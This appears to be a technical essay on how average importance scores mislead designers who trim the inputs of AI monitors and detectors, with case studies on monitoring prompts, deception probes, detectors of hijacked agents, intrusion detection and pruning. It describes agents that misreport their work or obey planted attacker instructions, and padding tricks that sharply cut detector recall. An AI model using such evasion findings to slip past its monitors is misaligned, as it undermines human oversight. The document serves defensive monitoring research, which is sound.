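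Suppose half of an agent's tasks call for deleting old records and half for keeping them, and a case is harmful when the agent does the opposite of what its task says. If all four combinations of task and action are equally common, half the cases are harmful whichever task the agent has, so a monitor that sees only the task description can do no better than guess. A monitor that sees only the access log can also do no better, because half of all deletions are legitimate. A monitor that sees both can classify every case correctly, but a designer who tests each input alone will give both a score of zero.

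Leave-one-out at first gives credit to both the task description and the log. If the designer then removes the task description for privacy reasons, the monitor can no longer use the log to detect a mismatch, so the log's score falls to zero. The log then looks like the obvious next input to cut, although it would become valuable again if the designer restored the task description.

Adding up inputs' separate scores can overstate or understate their importance as a group. In *FORTE* (2026), a framework for retiring features from recommendation systems, the separate effects of one group of features on AUROC added up to 6.554%, but their measured joint effect was 3.084%. In *LUCID*, Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026) studied a model of hourly bicycle rentals and found that during the day, temperature, humidity and season mattered substantially more as a group than the sum of their separate scores.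 Temperature and season largely accounted for the gap, probably because each can be predicted from the other. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) proposes a version of leave-one-out that separates out such joint effects.

### Measures that ignore the monitor's threshold

AUROC is an average too. It equals recall averaged over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a monitor runs at one rate, often 1% or less. Rates below 1% are only a hundredth of the range being averaged, so an input that improves recall only at those rates can add at most 0.01 to AUROC. If the input also improves recall only on family C, which makes up 1% of the attacks, it can add at most 0.0001.

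*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recall can change over a narrow range of false-positive rates. It trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect agents that misreport what they did. The probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the runs containing false claims. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught them all. These percentages are rough because there were only 37 such runs. Still, a designer who dropped an input because AUROC hardly changed would not know how recall at 1% had changed.

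AUROC may rank monitors in the wrong order. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for five deception probes on data unlike their training data. The probe with an AUROC of 0.679 caught 1.8% of deceptive cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while the one with an AUROC of 0.571 caught 2.3%, though that difference in recall is small enough to be chance. Some test sets were too small to measure recall at this rate, because with fewer than 100 harmless cases a single false alarm exceeds 1%.

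The mix of harmless cases creates a similar problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested detectors of agents that had followed an attacker's planted instructions. When 2% of sessions were attacks, one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 11.7% of its alerts would be real, compared with 3.9% if they were all easily mistaken for attacks. An input that mainly helps a monitor recognize an uncommon kind of suspicious-looking session as harmless can therefore have low average importance, yet save reviewers a lot of time wherever that kind becomes common.

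### Attack families missing from the test set

If the red team writes no attacks in family C, then p_C is zero and the family drops out of the formula. Removing the access log changes nothing on the remaining 990 attacks in the example, so the log scores zero. A useless input also scores zero, and no calculation on that test set can distinguish it from the log, even one that breaks recall down by family.

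Abbasi and colleagues provide evidence that an input's importance can change when the cases change. They compared a detector that read ten features of an agent's behaviour, such as the length of the session, with one that also read which tools the agent had called. The difference between their AUROCs is in effect a refitted leave-one-out score for the tool names. When all the tools were familiar, adding the names raised AUROC by 0.049. When the researchers hid enough names that only 48% of calls were to a known tool, the difference was −0.005, too small to distinguish from zero. When they hid every name, it was −0.043, so the names made the detector worse.

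Most of the damage came from how the detector handled tools it had never seen. After training on some examples without tool names, it performed about as well on unfamiliar domains as the detector that read only behaviour. The problem was therefore partly a flaw in the detector, but a designer who had measured importance only on familiar tools would not have known about it.

Detectors did even worse when moved to another benchmark. Those trained on one collection of agent sessions had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on a second, where guessing gives 0.5. A text-reading detector trained on the second collection reached 0.996 there, largely by recognizing that someone had planted instructions. Five phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the benign sessions. An importance score from that collection would rank the text of tool results very highly, mostly because the benchmark's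 attacks reuse the same wording.

The researchers also tested attacks padded with extra text, which their original test set lacked. The behavioural detector depended heavily on the length of tool results. Removing the two features that measured length lowered its AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22 in every unfamiliar domain. But the attacker writes part of those results. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted instructions cut recall from 77.1% to 3.3% for the detector that read behaviour and tool names, but only from 79.6% to 53.1% for one that read the text of each step. The researchers did not check whether the longer instructions would still hijack an agent. Even so, the original attacks alone would have made length look like one of the inputs most worth keeping, and would not have shown the text's advantage on padded attacks.

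Designers can roughly estimate this risk by leaving known categories of attack out of a detector's training, then testing it on them. Guo and colleagues withheld whole categories, five methods at a time, and their detector still caught 78.1% of the withheld attacks, and 63.8% in the weakest category. Such tests estimate performance on unfamiliar attacks only to the extent that future attacks resemble published ones.

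### When an average does reveal a rare effect

A rare effect can still have a high average importance if it is large. Wang and colleagues built a model in which one feature is active in only 2% of cases but adds 20 to the prediction when it is. An ordinary feature affects every case by a much smaller amount. They measured importance by conditional permutation, squaring the change in the prediction, and the rare feature averaged 15.68, compared with 3 for the ordinary feature.

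Replacing the rare feature's value changes the prediction only if exactly one of the old and new values is in the active 2%. The probability of this is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0392. The prediction then changes by 20, which squares to 400, so the rare feature scores 0.0392 × 400, or 15.68. Without squaring, the rare feature would have scored 0.78 and the ordinary one about 1.36, reversing their order.

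Squaring lets a large effect make up for a small share of cases. In this model, the rare feature comes out ahead once its effect exceeds about 8.7 with squaring, or about 35 without it.

This can't happen with recall, because a missed attack counts as one miss, however far its suspicion score fell and however much damage it did. So even an input with a large effect can't score above its family's share. Squared error has the same limit if suspicion scores run from 0 to 1.

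Log loss, a common measure for classifiers, has no upper limit. For each attack, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the monitor gave that the case was an attack. Suppose that removing the access log lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.001 on the eight attacks lost from family C, that removing the task description lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 on the 27 attacks lost from family A, and that nothing else changes. Averaged over all 1,000 attacks, removing the access log raises the loss by about 0.054 and removing the task description raises it by about 0.011, so the access log now ranks first.

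That result depends on the monitor giving the eight attacks a very low probability. If the probability fell only to 0.4, the log would score about 0.006 and rank second again. Log loss is also sensitive to labelling mistakes, because one harmless transcript marked as an attack can add as much to the average as a real attack the monitor confidently missed.

Even a high average does not show in which cases an input matters. In another of Wang and colleagues' models, a switch decides which of two features determines the prediction. The switch and both features each have an average importance of 1, although each prediction depends on only one of the features. The difference appears only in the scores for individual cases, where the switched-off feature scores zero.

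## What happened when monitors and detectors were trimmed

None of the studies described here runs the most direct test of the problem, which would be to rank an AI monitor's inputs with an attribution score such as SHAP, remove the lowest-ranked ones, and count the rare attacks that the trimmed monitor then misses. The closest studies remove either sections of a monitor's instructions or features from a network intrusion detector. Others remove model weights instead of inputs. Several report results separately for each kind of case, so readers can compare a cut's average effect with its effect on the worst-affected kind.

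### Cutting sections from a monitoring prompt

Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026) measures how much each section of a monitor's instructions contributes. The company, which evaluates and monitors AI agents, divided a prompt of about 281 lines into 15 parts, including a definition of the failure to look for, questions about context, a step-by-step reasoning procedure, a rubric explaining each score from 1 to 10, and a worked example. Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then used full and shortened versions of the prompt to score the severity of 1,094 coding-agent transcripts. The transcripts covered five failure modes: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, failures to follow instructions, safety and security problems, and deletions the user had not authorized.

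Apollo Research compared each score with a reference score from a more elaborate pipeline that combined several model judgments. With the full prompt, the average error was 0.975 points. Resampling the transcripts suggested that chance could shift this average by about 0.04 points, so smaller changes may be noise.

Telling the models to score without first writing out their reasoning raised the error by 0.254, by far the largest effect of any single cut. Removing the rubric added 0.084, and removing the worked example added 0.045. The other five cuts each changed the error by less than 0.03, and some reduced it. A designer who relied on leave-one-out scores would conclude that these sections use tokens and contribute nothing.

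These figures are averages over the five failure modes, and they can hide opposite effects. One test removed the definition of the failure, the lists of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and the instruction to judge only the agent's own actions, all together. It kept the reasoning procedure, rubric, worked example and context questions. The average error rose by 0.015, well within the noise, but the error rose by 0.159 (about 20%) on exposed personal data and fell by 0.149 (about 13%) on instruction failures.

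Results for a single failure mode are noisier than the average, because each mode has only about a fifth of the transcripts. If the noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the noise floor for one failure mode is about 0.04 × √5, or 0.09. Apollo Research reports 40 results for single cuts in single failure modes. Only six exceed 0.09, four from removing the written reasoning and two from removing the rubric. The other 34 are too small to show that a section matters for one failure mode and not for another.

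The changes of +0.159 and −0.149 exceed 0.09, but Apollo Research tried six joint cuts on five failure modes, which gave 30 chances for a large difference to appear by luck. Two similar cuts also raised the error on personal data, by 0.126 and 0.077, and lowered it on instruction failures, by 0.109 and 0.090. This is only weak confirmation, because those cuts removed many of the same sections and Apollo Research compared them with the same run of the full prompt.

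A comparison in which the models also used their built-in reasoning at a high setting gives better support. Deleting the whole step-by-step procedure raised the average error by only 0.062, but it raised the error on personal data by 0.172 and lowered the error on instruction failures by 0.201.

With built-in reasoning switched off, deleting the same procedure had lowered performance by 0.330 on average. The section that mattered most in one configuration therefore contributed less than a fifth as much in another. A designer who changes a monitor's underlying model or its settings should measure the importance scores again.

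The experiment also shows that separate scores can badly mispredict the effect of a large cut. One version of the prompt kept the reasoning procedure but dropped the definition, context questions, behaviour lists, rubric, worked example and the instruction about the agent's own actions. The losses from removing those six parts separately add up to 0.078, but removing them together lowered performance by 0.471, six times as much. Apollo Research attributes such gaps to partial redundancy between sections. For example, once the other sections had been removed, dropping the rubric lowered performance by 0.102 and dropping the worked example lowered it by 0.132, but dropping both lowered it by 0.412. Each had partly made up for the loss of the other, much like the two copies of the command record in the earlier example.

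This evidence has limits as a guide to trimming inputs. The sections are instructions, so deleting one leaves the evidence in the transcript.

Apollo Research also measured errors in severity scores rather than missed attacks. If a shorter prompt makes every personal-data score one point too low, the error rises sharply, but lowering the threshold by one point restores every lost flag. The transcripts' rankings mostly stayed the same, and among the single cuts, only removing the written reasoning changed the rank correlation with the reference scores by more than noise. A team that applies one severity threshold to all five failure modes could still lose flags where scores dropped.

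Apollo Research used the rubric to produce the reference scores, so monitors' scores would probably match them less closely without the rubric, even if the rubric did nothing to improve the monitors' judgment.

### Compressing the prompt instead

Apollo Research also shortened the prompt by rewriting its sections in fewer words. The table shows how much each version changed the error compared with the full prompt.

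| Version of the prompt | Lines | Average | Credentials | Personal data | Instructions | Security | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted down to reasoning, rubric, example and context | About 200 | +0.015 | +0.057 | +0.159 | −0.149 | −0.018 | +0.026 |
| Deleted down to reasoning and example | 147 | +0.161 | +0.229 | +0.215 | −0.006 | +0.231 | +0.138 |
| Deleted down to reasoning and rubric | 114 | +0.191 | +0.101 | +0.445 | −0.033 | +0.311 | +0.133 |
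| Deleted down to reasoning | 95 | +0.471 | +0.481 | +0.610 | +0.098 | +0.549 | +0.618 |
| Compressed | 127 | +0.044 | +0.102 | −0.030 | −0.042 | +0.154 | +0.038 |
| Short | 74 | +0.064 | +0.362 | +0.121 | −0.149 | −0.097 | +0.084 |
| Very short | 34 | +0.173 | +0.205 | +0.610 | −0.051 | +0.006 | +0.094 |

At similar lengths, compression did much better than deletion. The 127-line compressed prompt reduced performance by 0.044, while the prompts Apollo Research had cut to 147 and 114 lines by deletion reduced it by 0.161 and 0.191. Even the 34-line compressed prompt did better on average than the 95-line version that kept only the reasoning procedure. The 127-line prompt has no worked example, for instance, and the 34-line prompt also lacks the context questions and behaviour lists, but a brief mention of a topic still seems to preserve much of the benefit of a long one.

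Compression raised the error more on some failure modes than on others. The compressed prompt did worst on security problems, the short prompt on credentials, and the very short prompt on personal data, where the error rose by 0.610, from 0.801 to 1.411. A designer who looked only at the average error, which rose by 0.064 with the short prompt, might accept that prompt without noticing that its error on credentials had risen by 39%. Checking one version also would not show which failure mode the next version will handle worse.

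### When less input might help

Trimming may also make a monitor more accurate, as Anthropic's padding tests suggested. Newer work finds that monitors do worse on longer inputs in realistic tasks too. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 300 software-engineering cases in which the monitor has to find decisions that a user should check and point to the evidence for them.

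A third of the cases come from real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads everything before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it. Averaged over three models, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence 66.7% of the time in the shortest third of these sessions and 42.2% of the time in the longest third.

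In another part of the benchmark, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in a codebase in ways its existing tests did not detect. The monitors' score for locating the changed code fell from 0.557 on the smallest inputs to 0.429 on the largest.

The short and long inputs were different cases, so the longer ones may simply have been harder. The comparison does not show that deleting text from a long session would have helped. Sun and colleagues' remedy was to organize the evidence. For coding sessions, their method groups the agent's actions by task and keeps the supporting evidence attached to each action. In the longest third of sessions, this raised the share with a correct citation by 10.8 percentage points. Designers may therefore be able to get some of the accuracy they hope to gain from trimming without discarding evidence.

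Codebases are too large for a monitor to read closely in full, so the method selects which parts of them the monitor examines. The researchers compared it with an adaptation of RepoGraph, an older tool that retrieves small groups of connected code. In one part of the benchmark, the task description omitted some requirements, and the monitor had to locate the code that implemented them. Compared with ordinary access to the repository, the new method improved this score for all eight models, while RepoGraph lowered it for seven. Both methods narrow what the monitor reads, so the difference must come from what they select and how they present it.

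The 2026 paper *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* finds that current monitors often perform better with less information, which is an argument for trimming. But an average improvement can hide a loss in one attack family, so designers need to measure the two effects separately.

### Intrusion detectors with fewer features

Researchers have been removing inputs from network intrusion detectors for much longer. These detectors take a row of numbers describing a network connection, such as its duration or the number of failed logins, and classify the connection as normal or an attack. Many studies use the NSL-KDD benchmark, which is derived from traffic simulated in 1998. Its attacks fall into four classes of very different sizes, so it is convenient for checking whether removing inputs makes detectors worse at catching rare attacks.

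In *An Ensemble Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Intrusion using Advance Feature Selection*, Al Masud and Mustafa (2026) used a chi-square test to rank 39 features by how strongly each was associated with the class of traffic. They trained two kinds of detector on the top feature, the top two, and so on, and measured the detection rate for each class, which is the share of that class identified correctly. One kind combined many copies of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The other used boosting, which trains decision trees in sequence so that later trees correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The last two columns show how many features gave the highest detection rate for each class.

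| Class | What the attacker does | Training records | Best number, naive Bayes | Best number, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS (denial of service) | Overloads a system so that legitimate users can't reach it | 45,927 | Fewer than 4 | 38 |
| Probe | Scans a network for information to use in an attack | 11,656 | More than 29 | 37 |
| R2L (remote to local) | Gains access to a machine from outside | 995 | More than 36 | 13 |
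| U2R (user to root) | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's | 52 | 12 | 4 |

The naive Bayes results fit the concern about average importance fairly well. A designer who tuned that detector for DoS attacks would keep three features or fewer, while the much rarer R2L attacks needed nearly all the features. This may be because the ranking favors features that help detect common attacks. DoS and Probe make up 98% of the attacks in the training data and tend to produce unusual numbers of connections and errors, and the features ranked 2nd to 16th are all counts or rates of this kind. Several features that describe what someone did after connecting rank much lower: failed logins are 23rd, newly created files 31st, and attempts to become the administrator last. At least one exception is the top-ranked feature, which records whether someone logged in as a guest.

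The boosted trees showed nearly the reverse pattern, detecting DoS best with 38 features and U2R best with 4. The best number of features for detecting a rare class therefore depends on the detector as well as the attack, so a result from one detector is a poor guide to trimming another.

Both patterns are rough. Al Masud and Mustafa chose the best number of features using the same test data on which they reported results, which favours feature counts that scored well by chance. The test data contain only 67 U2R attacks, so each one changes the U2R detection rate by 1.5 percentage points. The researchers also did not hold the false-positive rate constant, so a detector with three features could achieve a high DoS detection rate by labelling too much traffic as DoS. They acknowledge that their preferred version, naive Bayes with 36 features, classifies normal traffic poorly. It correctly identified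 82% of DoS, 91% of Probe, 33% of R2L and 60% of U2R attacks.

### Choosing features for the rare classes

Older studies show that removing features can help with rare attacks when researchers choose the features with those attacks in mind. In *Relevant Feature Selection Model Using Data Mining for Intrusion Detection System*, Madbouly, Gody and Barakat (2014) looked for important features separately for each class in KDD'99, the dataset from which NSL-KDD derives. None of the five features they found most consistently for U2R were among the 13 they found for DoS, so a ranking designed for DoS could have discarded all five.

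They began with a small set of features useful for every class, then tried adding features that mattered for U2R, the rarest class, followed by those for R2L and Probe. They kept an added feature only if it did not reduce detection of any class. They combined this with a second search that deleted features one at a time from a larger set, and ended with 11 of the original 41 features.

The resulting detector did better than the full version on both U2R and R2L and equally well on DoS. It classified fewer Probe attacks correctly (2,076 of 2,131, compared with 2,094) but let slightly fewer through, mistaking 23 for normal traffic where the full version mistook 27. The remaining errors confused one type of attack with another. The gains for rare classes are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers tested the detector on parts of the same dataset that they had used to select the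 features.

In *Adaptive Layered Approach using Machine Learning Techniques with Gain Ratio* (2012), Ibrahim, Badr and Shaheen also chose features for each class, but their results depended on the classifier. Their system first decided whether a connection was an attack, then passed attacks to a separate classifier for each class. They gave the U2R classifier 8 features and the R2L classifier 7, and compared them with versions that used all 41 features.

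| Type of classifier | U2R recall, 41 features | U2R recall, 8 features | R2L recall, 41 features | R2L recall, 7 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 75.4% | 100% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 96.6% | 100% | 24.7% | 100% |
| Neural network | 39.3% | 32.7% | 22.9% | 2.1% |

The decision tree and naive Bayes improved on both rare classes, but the neural network lost nearly all its recall on R2L, which fell to 2.1% even as its accuracy on that class rose from 24.8% to 88.2%. Ibrahim and colleagues concluded that selecting features had significantly improved accuracy on both rare classes for all three kinds of classifier. A designer reading that conclusion would not know that the trimmed neural network missed almost all R2L attacks.

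Several scores in this study were perfect, which suggests the test may have been too easy. The classifiers were also naming attacks that the first part of the system had already flagged, so a mistake would give an administrator the wrong label but would not hide the attack completely. Still, the results show that a set of features chosen for a rare class may suit one classifier and harm another.

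### Pruning features with SHAP

*Explainable AI for Enhancing IDS Against Advanced Persistent Kill Chain* (Shaker, Al-Musawi and Hassan, 2025) is the closest of these studies to pruning by attribution. It covers advanced persistent threats, in which an attacker stays inside a network for a long time and works through several phases. The dataset has labels for five phases, from reconnaissance to data theft, and 98.3% of its records are normal traffic.

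Shaker and colleagues trained a classifier on 77 features and ranked them by SHAP. They then added features in order of rank until the classifier's average performance across the six classes stopped improving, at 12 features. Accuracy rounded to 100% with either 12 or 77 features. With 12, macro recall, the unweighted average of recall over the six classes, fell from 94% to 93%, and training time fell from 190 seconds to 68.

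If the average across six classes falls by one point, the score for one of them could have fallen by six points, or by more if other classes improved. The rarest class, the attacker's initial break-in, has 30 test records, so a six-point fall would mean about two more missed attacks. With 12 features, the classifier caught 87% of the initial break-ins and 87% of the data theft, the lowest figures for any class. Shaker and colleagues do not give these figures for all 77 features, so their results do not show whether trimming caused those misses.

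Trimming may have weakened the detection of data theft. In the phase-by-phase analysis, variation in packet length was the most influential feature for detecting data theft, but it is not among the 12 features kept. A related feature, which measures the same variation in only one direction of traffic, was kept and may provide most of the same information. Without a test of the full classifier on data theft, the effect of this substitution is unknown.

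The comparison with other selection methods is more favourable to SHAP. Macro recall was between 78% and 90% with the four alternatives, and lowest with the chi-square test, which Al Masud and Mustafa used for their ranking. The researchers calculated the SHAP values on the test set, which may have given SHAP some advantage. Still, a 15-point gap between two methods shows that the choice of importance score can matter much more than the one-point loss from removing 65 features.

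### What happens when engineers prune weights

Studies of weight pruning offer only an analogy for trimming inputs, but they compare the same model before and after pruning, class by class.

Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, pruned a small neural network that sorts traffic from internet-connected devices into 34 classes. Biswas removed the 80% of weights closest to zero in each layer, then briefly trained the rest. Across five independently trained networks, accuracy fell from 70.8% to 55.2%. Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and weights all classes equally, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. Biswas counted a class as damaged if its recall fell by at least 10 percentage points, and by more than its normal variation, in at least three of the five networks. By that standard, pruning damaged 17 of the 34 classes. In one network, recall on a common type of flooding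 attack fell from 68% to zero.

The pruned detector labelled 0.88% of attacks as harmless, down from 4.35% before pruning. But it confused one type of attack with another, and it flagged 82.1% of harmless traffic, up from 32.1%. An evaluator who checked only how well it detected attacks, regardless of type, could have rated it an improvement, because its F1 score for that task rose slightly, from 0.969 to 0.972. However, the comparison does not hold the false-positive rate constant. Raising the threshold to remove the extra false alarms might well make the detector miss some of the attacks it now catches.

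Biswas traced the damage to the network's first layer, which had only 192 weights. Removing 80% of them left 38 and cut off nearly half the layer's filters from the input. Leaving this layer unpruned reduced the loss in macro-F1 from 0.271 to 0.013 and the damaged classes from 17 to 2. Removing the smallest weights across the whole network, instead of the same share from every layer, worked equally well and damaged no classes. A different kind of network, left with slightly fewer weights than the first, also lost only 0.013. The damage therefore depended mainly on which weights were removed, not how many.

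The same mistake is possible with a monitor's inputs. Cutting every input by the same percentage does the most harm to short ones. If a designer shortens each input to a fifth of its length, plenty of the agent's commands may remain, but almost nothing of a short access log.

The repair does not carry over as easily to trimmed inputs. Biswas recovered most of the loss without changing any weights, by recalculating the running averages used to rescale the network's internal signals. Even before this repair, a simple classifier could still identify every collapsed class from the pruned network's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.908. The information was therefore still present in the network and could be recovered, but information from a deleted input never enters the network at all.

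### Rare diseases in pruned image classifiers

In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning harms rare classes more than common ones in medical images. This effect is called long-tail forgetting, after the long tail of uncommon classes in such datasets. They used chest X-rays with 20 labels and photographs of skin lesions in 8 categories. The most common label in the X-ray training data appeared 507 times as often as the rarest. They pruned two kinds of network by four methods, removing between 5% and 95% of the weights.

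The researchers recorded how much pruning it took to reduce each class's average precision by 20%. Average precision measures how well the classifier ranks images of a class above other images. Rarer classes usually reached that 20% drop with less pruning, and they usually lost more average precision when 95% of the weights were removed. Some classes did not follow this trend, but it appeared with all four methods, in both datasets and in both kinds of network.

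One of the four methods removed weights at random. It damaged every class quickly, but rare classes still tended to suffer more. Random pruning doesn't use an importance score, so an average that undercounts rare classes can't explain this result. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognize a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so removing any weights is more likely to remove something the rare class depends on. Rare attacks may have a similar weakness if they leave only one trace, but the study does not test how a designer's choice of importance score contributes to the problem.

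The pruning method affected how much damage occurred. SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, generally preserved individual classes best. Removing the smallest weights worked well up to a point, then failed abruptly. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers trained the SNIP networks after pruning but did not retrain the networks that had lost their smallest weights.

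Biswas found that most of this damage disappeared once a tiny first layer was left unpruned, while Khalid and colleagues found that every method harmed rare classes. The two results are compatible, since the networks differ greatly in size and Biswas also found a small loss that remained after the fix. Biswas's result gives designers a reason to look for a specific, correctable cause before accepting a loss in one class as an unavoidable result of using a smaller model.

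### A safety classifier that kept its most-used parts

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a pruned classifier that is closer to an AI monitor. Iris, from the AI company Reflection, reads conversations between users and AI assistants and gives a score for each of 14 categories of harm. Its developers built it from a larger mixture-of-experts language model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them.

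The developers kept 18 of the model's 32 layers, because simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity at each layer identified harmful content better at layer 18 than at the end. These classifiers were tested on whether a conversation violated any of the 14 categories, so the results would not have shown if one category needed the later layers. The developers also kept half the experts in each layer, choosing the ones the model used most often on a sample of 34,100 examples. The experts they kept had handled 78% of the tokens on average.

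Selecting experts by how often the model uses them has the same weakness as selecting by average importance. An expert used only for conversations about chemical weapons, for example, could be among the first removed. The developers balanced their sample across data sources, but that does not ensure that every category of harm was well represented. They then trained the pruned model on about 167,000 examples, which may have restored whatever the pruning had removed.

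The developers report results for each category, with a threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless items. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall, ranging from 61.1% for chemical weapons to 88.3% for grooming and other coercive control. It caught 93.2% of harmful responses, and at least 86% in every category. These are good results for a classifier that uses so little computation. The seven other models in the comparison used 2 to 14 times as much, and none caught as many harmful requests or responses at that threshold.

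But the comparison by category includes only Iris and those other models. Without results for an unpruned Iris, it can't show whether pruning caused the weak result on chemical weapons. The best of the other models caught only 65.6% of those requests, which suggests that the requests are hard to detect anyway. To isolate the effect of pruning, the developers would need to give the unpruned model the same training, set its threshold to the same 5% limit, and compare the two versions category by category.

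## Importance scores that look at rare cases

A designer can use the leave-one-out runs to score inputs by their effect on the detection of rare attacks. The only extra work is to keep the verdict on each attack as well as the total, and to label each attack with its family and the harm it would do.

That record is enough to calculate every score in the table below. The two inputs come from the earlier example of 1,000 test attacks, in which only the 10 attacks in family C depend on the access log.

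| Score | Access log | Task description |
|---|---|---|
| Average importance | 0.008 | 0.027 |
| Worst-family importance | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Equal weight for each family | 0.267 | 0.010 |
| Harm-weighted importance, if a miss in family C does 100 times the harm | 800 | 27 |
| Unique catches | 8, all in family C | 27, all in family A |
| Rise in the 99th percentile of harm | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in average harm over the worst 1% of attacks | 79.2 | 0 |

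Four of the six alternatives to average importance rank the log first.

### Scoring each family separately

Instead of averaging an input's family importance over all the attacks, a designer can use its largest value:

Worst-family importance(i) = the largest family importance(i, k) over all families k

For families A, B and C, the access log scores 0, 0 and 0.80, and the task description scores 0.03, 0 and 0. The log's worst-family score is therefore 0.80 and the task description's is 0.03, which reverses their ranking by average importance. A designer who cut the input with the lower worst-family score would remove the task description and keep the log.

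The maximum ignores every family except the worst-affected one. An input that lowers recall by 0.15 in one family ranks above an input that lowers it by 0.10 in each of 20 families. As with leave-one-out, an input can also score low because its duplicate remains, so the designer has to remove duplicates together to measure their value.

Averaging over the families takes all of them into account:

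Equal-weight importance(i) = (1 / number of families) × sum, over every family k, of family importance(i, k)

The result is the same as for a test set with equal numbers of attacks in each family. But an input that matters to only one of K families can't score above 1/K, so the score becomes less sensitive to such inputs as the number of families grows. With 40 families, the log would score 0.02, and an input that contributed 0.03 to recall in every family would outrank it.

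Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix (2013), in *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests*, tested a similar correction for two classes of unequal size. They simulated data with 15 informative variables and 50 irrelevant ones. As they made one class rarer, permutation importance based on the error rate became worse at distinguishing the informative variables from the irrelevant ones. A version based on AUC (another name for AUROC), which gives both classes equal weight, did better on unbalanced data and about as well on balanced data. In a monitor, this version would correct for attacks being rarer than harmless transcripts, but not for family C being rare among attacks.

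### Weighting attacks by harm

If h_k is the harm done by one missed attack in family k, then:

Harm-weighted importance(i) = sum, over every family k, of h_k × (extra attacks missed in family k without input i)

If the three families have harms of 1, 1 and 100, removing the log adds 800 units of harm (8 × 100), and removing the task description adds 27 (27 × 1).

The weight of 100 is a judgement, and people could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of ten. That would not change the decision in this example, because even a weight of 10 is well above the break-even ratio of about 3.4 found earlier. Reporting the break-even ratio is therefore more useful than reporting a score that depends on one chosen weight.

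The ranking also depends on how common each attack family is in practice. If family A still makes up 90% of real attacks and a miss in family C does 100 times the harm, the log ranks first only if family C accounts for more than about 1 in 3,000 attacks. A designer who gives a family a large weight because missing it would be catastrophic also needs some estimate of how likely it is.

Large weights also magnify noise. Suppose, as before, that random variation between runs turns 3% of attacks from catches into misses and another 3% from misses into catches. Removing an input with no effect on family C would then appear to lose at least one of the family's ten attacks about one time in five. Each loss adds 100 units to the input's score, nearly four times the task description's total.

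### Counting unique catches

An input's unique catches are the attacks that no remaining input reveals. The simplest way to count them is to compare verdicts:

Unique catches(i) = number of attacks that the full monitor flags and the monitor without input i misses

The log has 8 unique catches and the task description has 27, so the totals rank the two inputs in the same order as average importance. The list of attacks is more useful than the count, because someone who reads the log's eight transcripts will notice that they all involve another employee's account. The list also shows losses that cancel out in the average. If removing an input makes the monitor miss eight attacks and catch eight that it used to miss, recall doesn't change, but the input still has eight unique catches.

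This simple count can include attacks whose evidence is still in the remaining inputs, because the trimmed monitor may miss an attack when other text distracts it. To check, the designer can rerun the monitor on each missed attack with smaller selections of those inputs. If the monitor flags the attack when it reads only the agent's commands, the evidence is still there, and better instructions might help the trimmed monitor catch it.

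With six inputs left, there are 63 possible selections. If the monitor ran once on each selection, with an independent 5% chance of flagging the attack by accident each time, there would be a 96% chance of at least one accidental flag. The designer should therefore count a selection as revealing the attack only if the monitor flags it in most of several repeated runs.

### Target and conditional sensitivity analysis

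Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they simulate systems such as aircraft or flood defences. Sensitivity analysis measures how uncertainty in a simulation's inputs affects its output, but an input that explains most of the everyday variation may have little to do with the rare failures. Raguet and Marrel (2018), in *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures*, distinguish two ways to focus on failures. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much each input influences whether a failure happens. Conditional sensitivity analysis measures how much each input influences the output when only failures are considered. They trace target sensitivity analysis back to environmental scientists who, in 1980, compared each input's values in critical cases with those in all other cases.

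Raguet and Marrel warn that the two analyses can give very different results. Suppose the weather puts a river either 1 metre above or 1 metre below its usual level, with equal probability. On 1% of days, whatever the weather, an upstream dam releases water that raises the river by 5 metres. The river floods when it is more than 3 metres above its usual level.

| Analysis | What it explains | Share due to weather | Share due to dam releases |
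|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Variation in the water level | 80% | 20% |
| Target | Whether there is a flood | 0% | 100% |
| Conditional | Variation in the water level during floods | 100% | 0% |

For target analysis, engineers replace the output with an indicator that equals 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. They then measure how much of the indicator's variance a set of inputs S explains. If p is the overall probability of failure:

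v(S) = variance of the probability of failure given the inputs in S / (p × (1 − p))

In *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) put this v(S) into the Shapley formula and called the results target Shapley effects. The effects are never negative and add up to 1, even when the inputs are correlated, so each one can be read as an input's share of the variation in whether the system fails.

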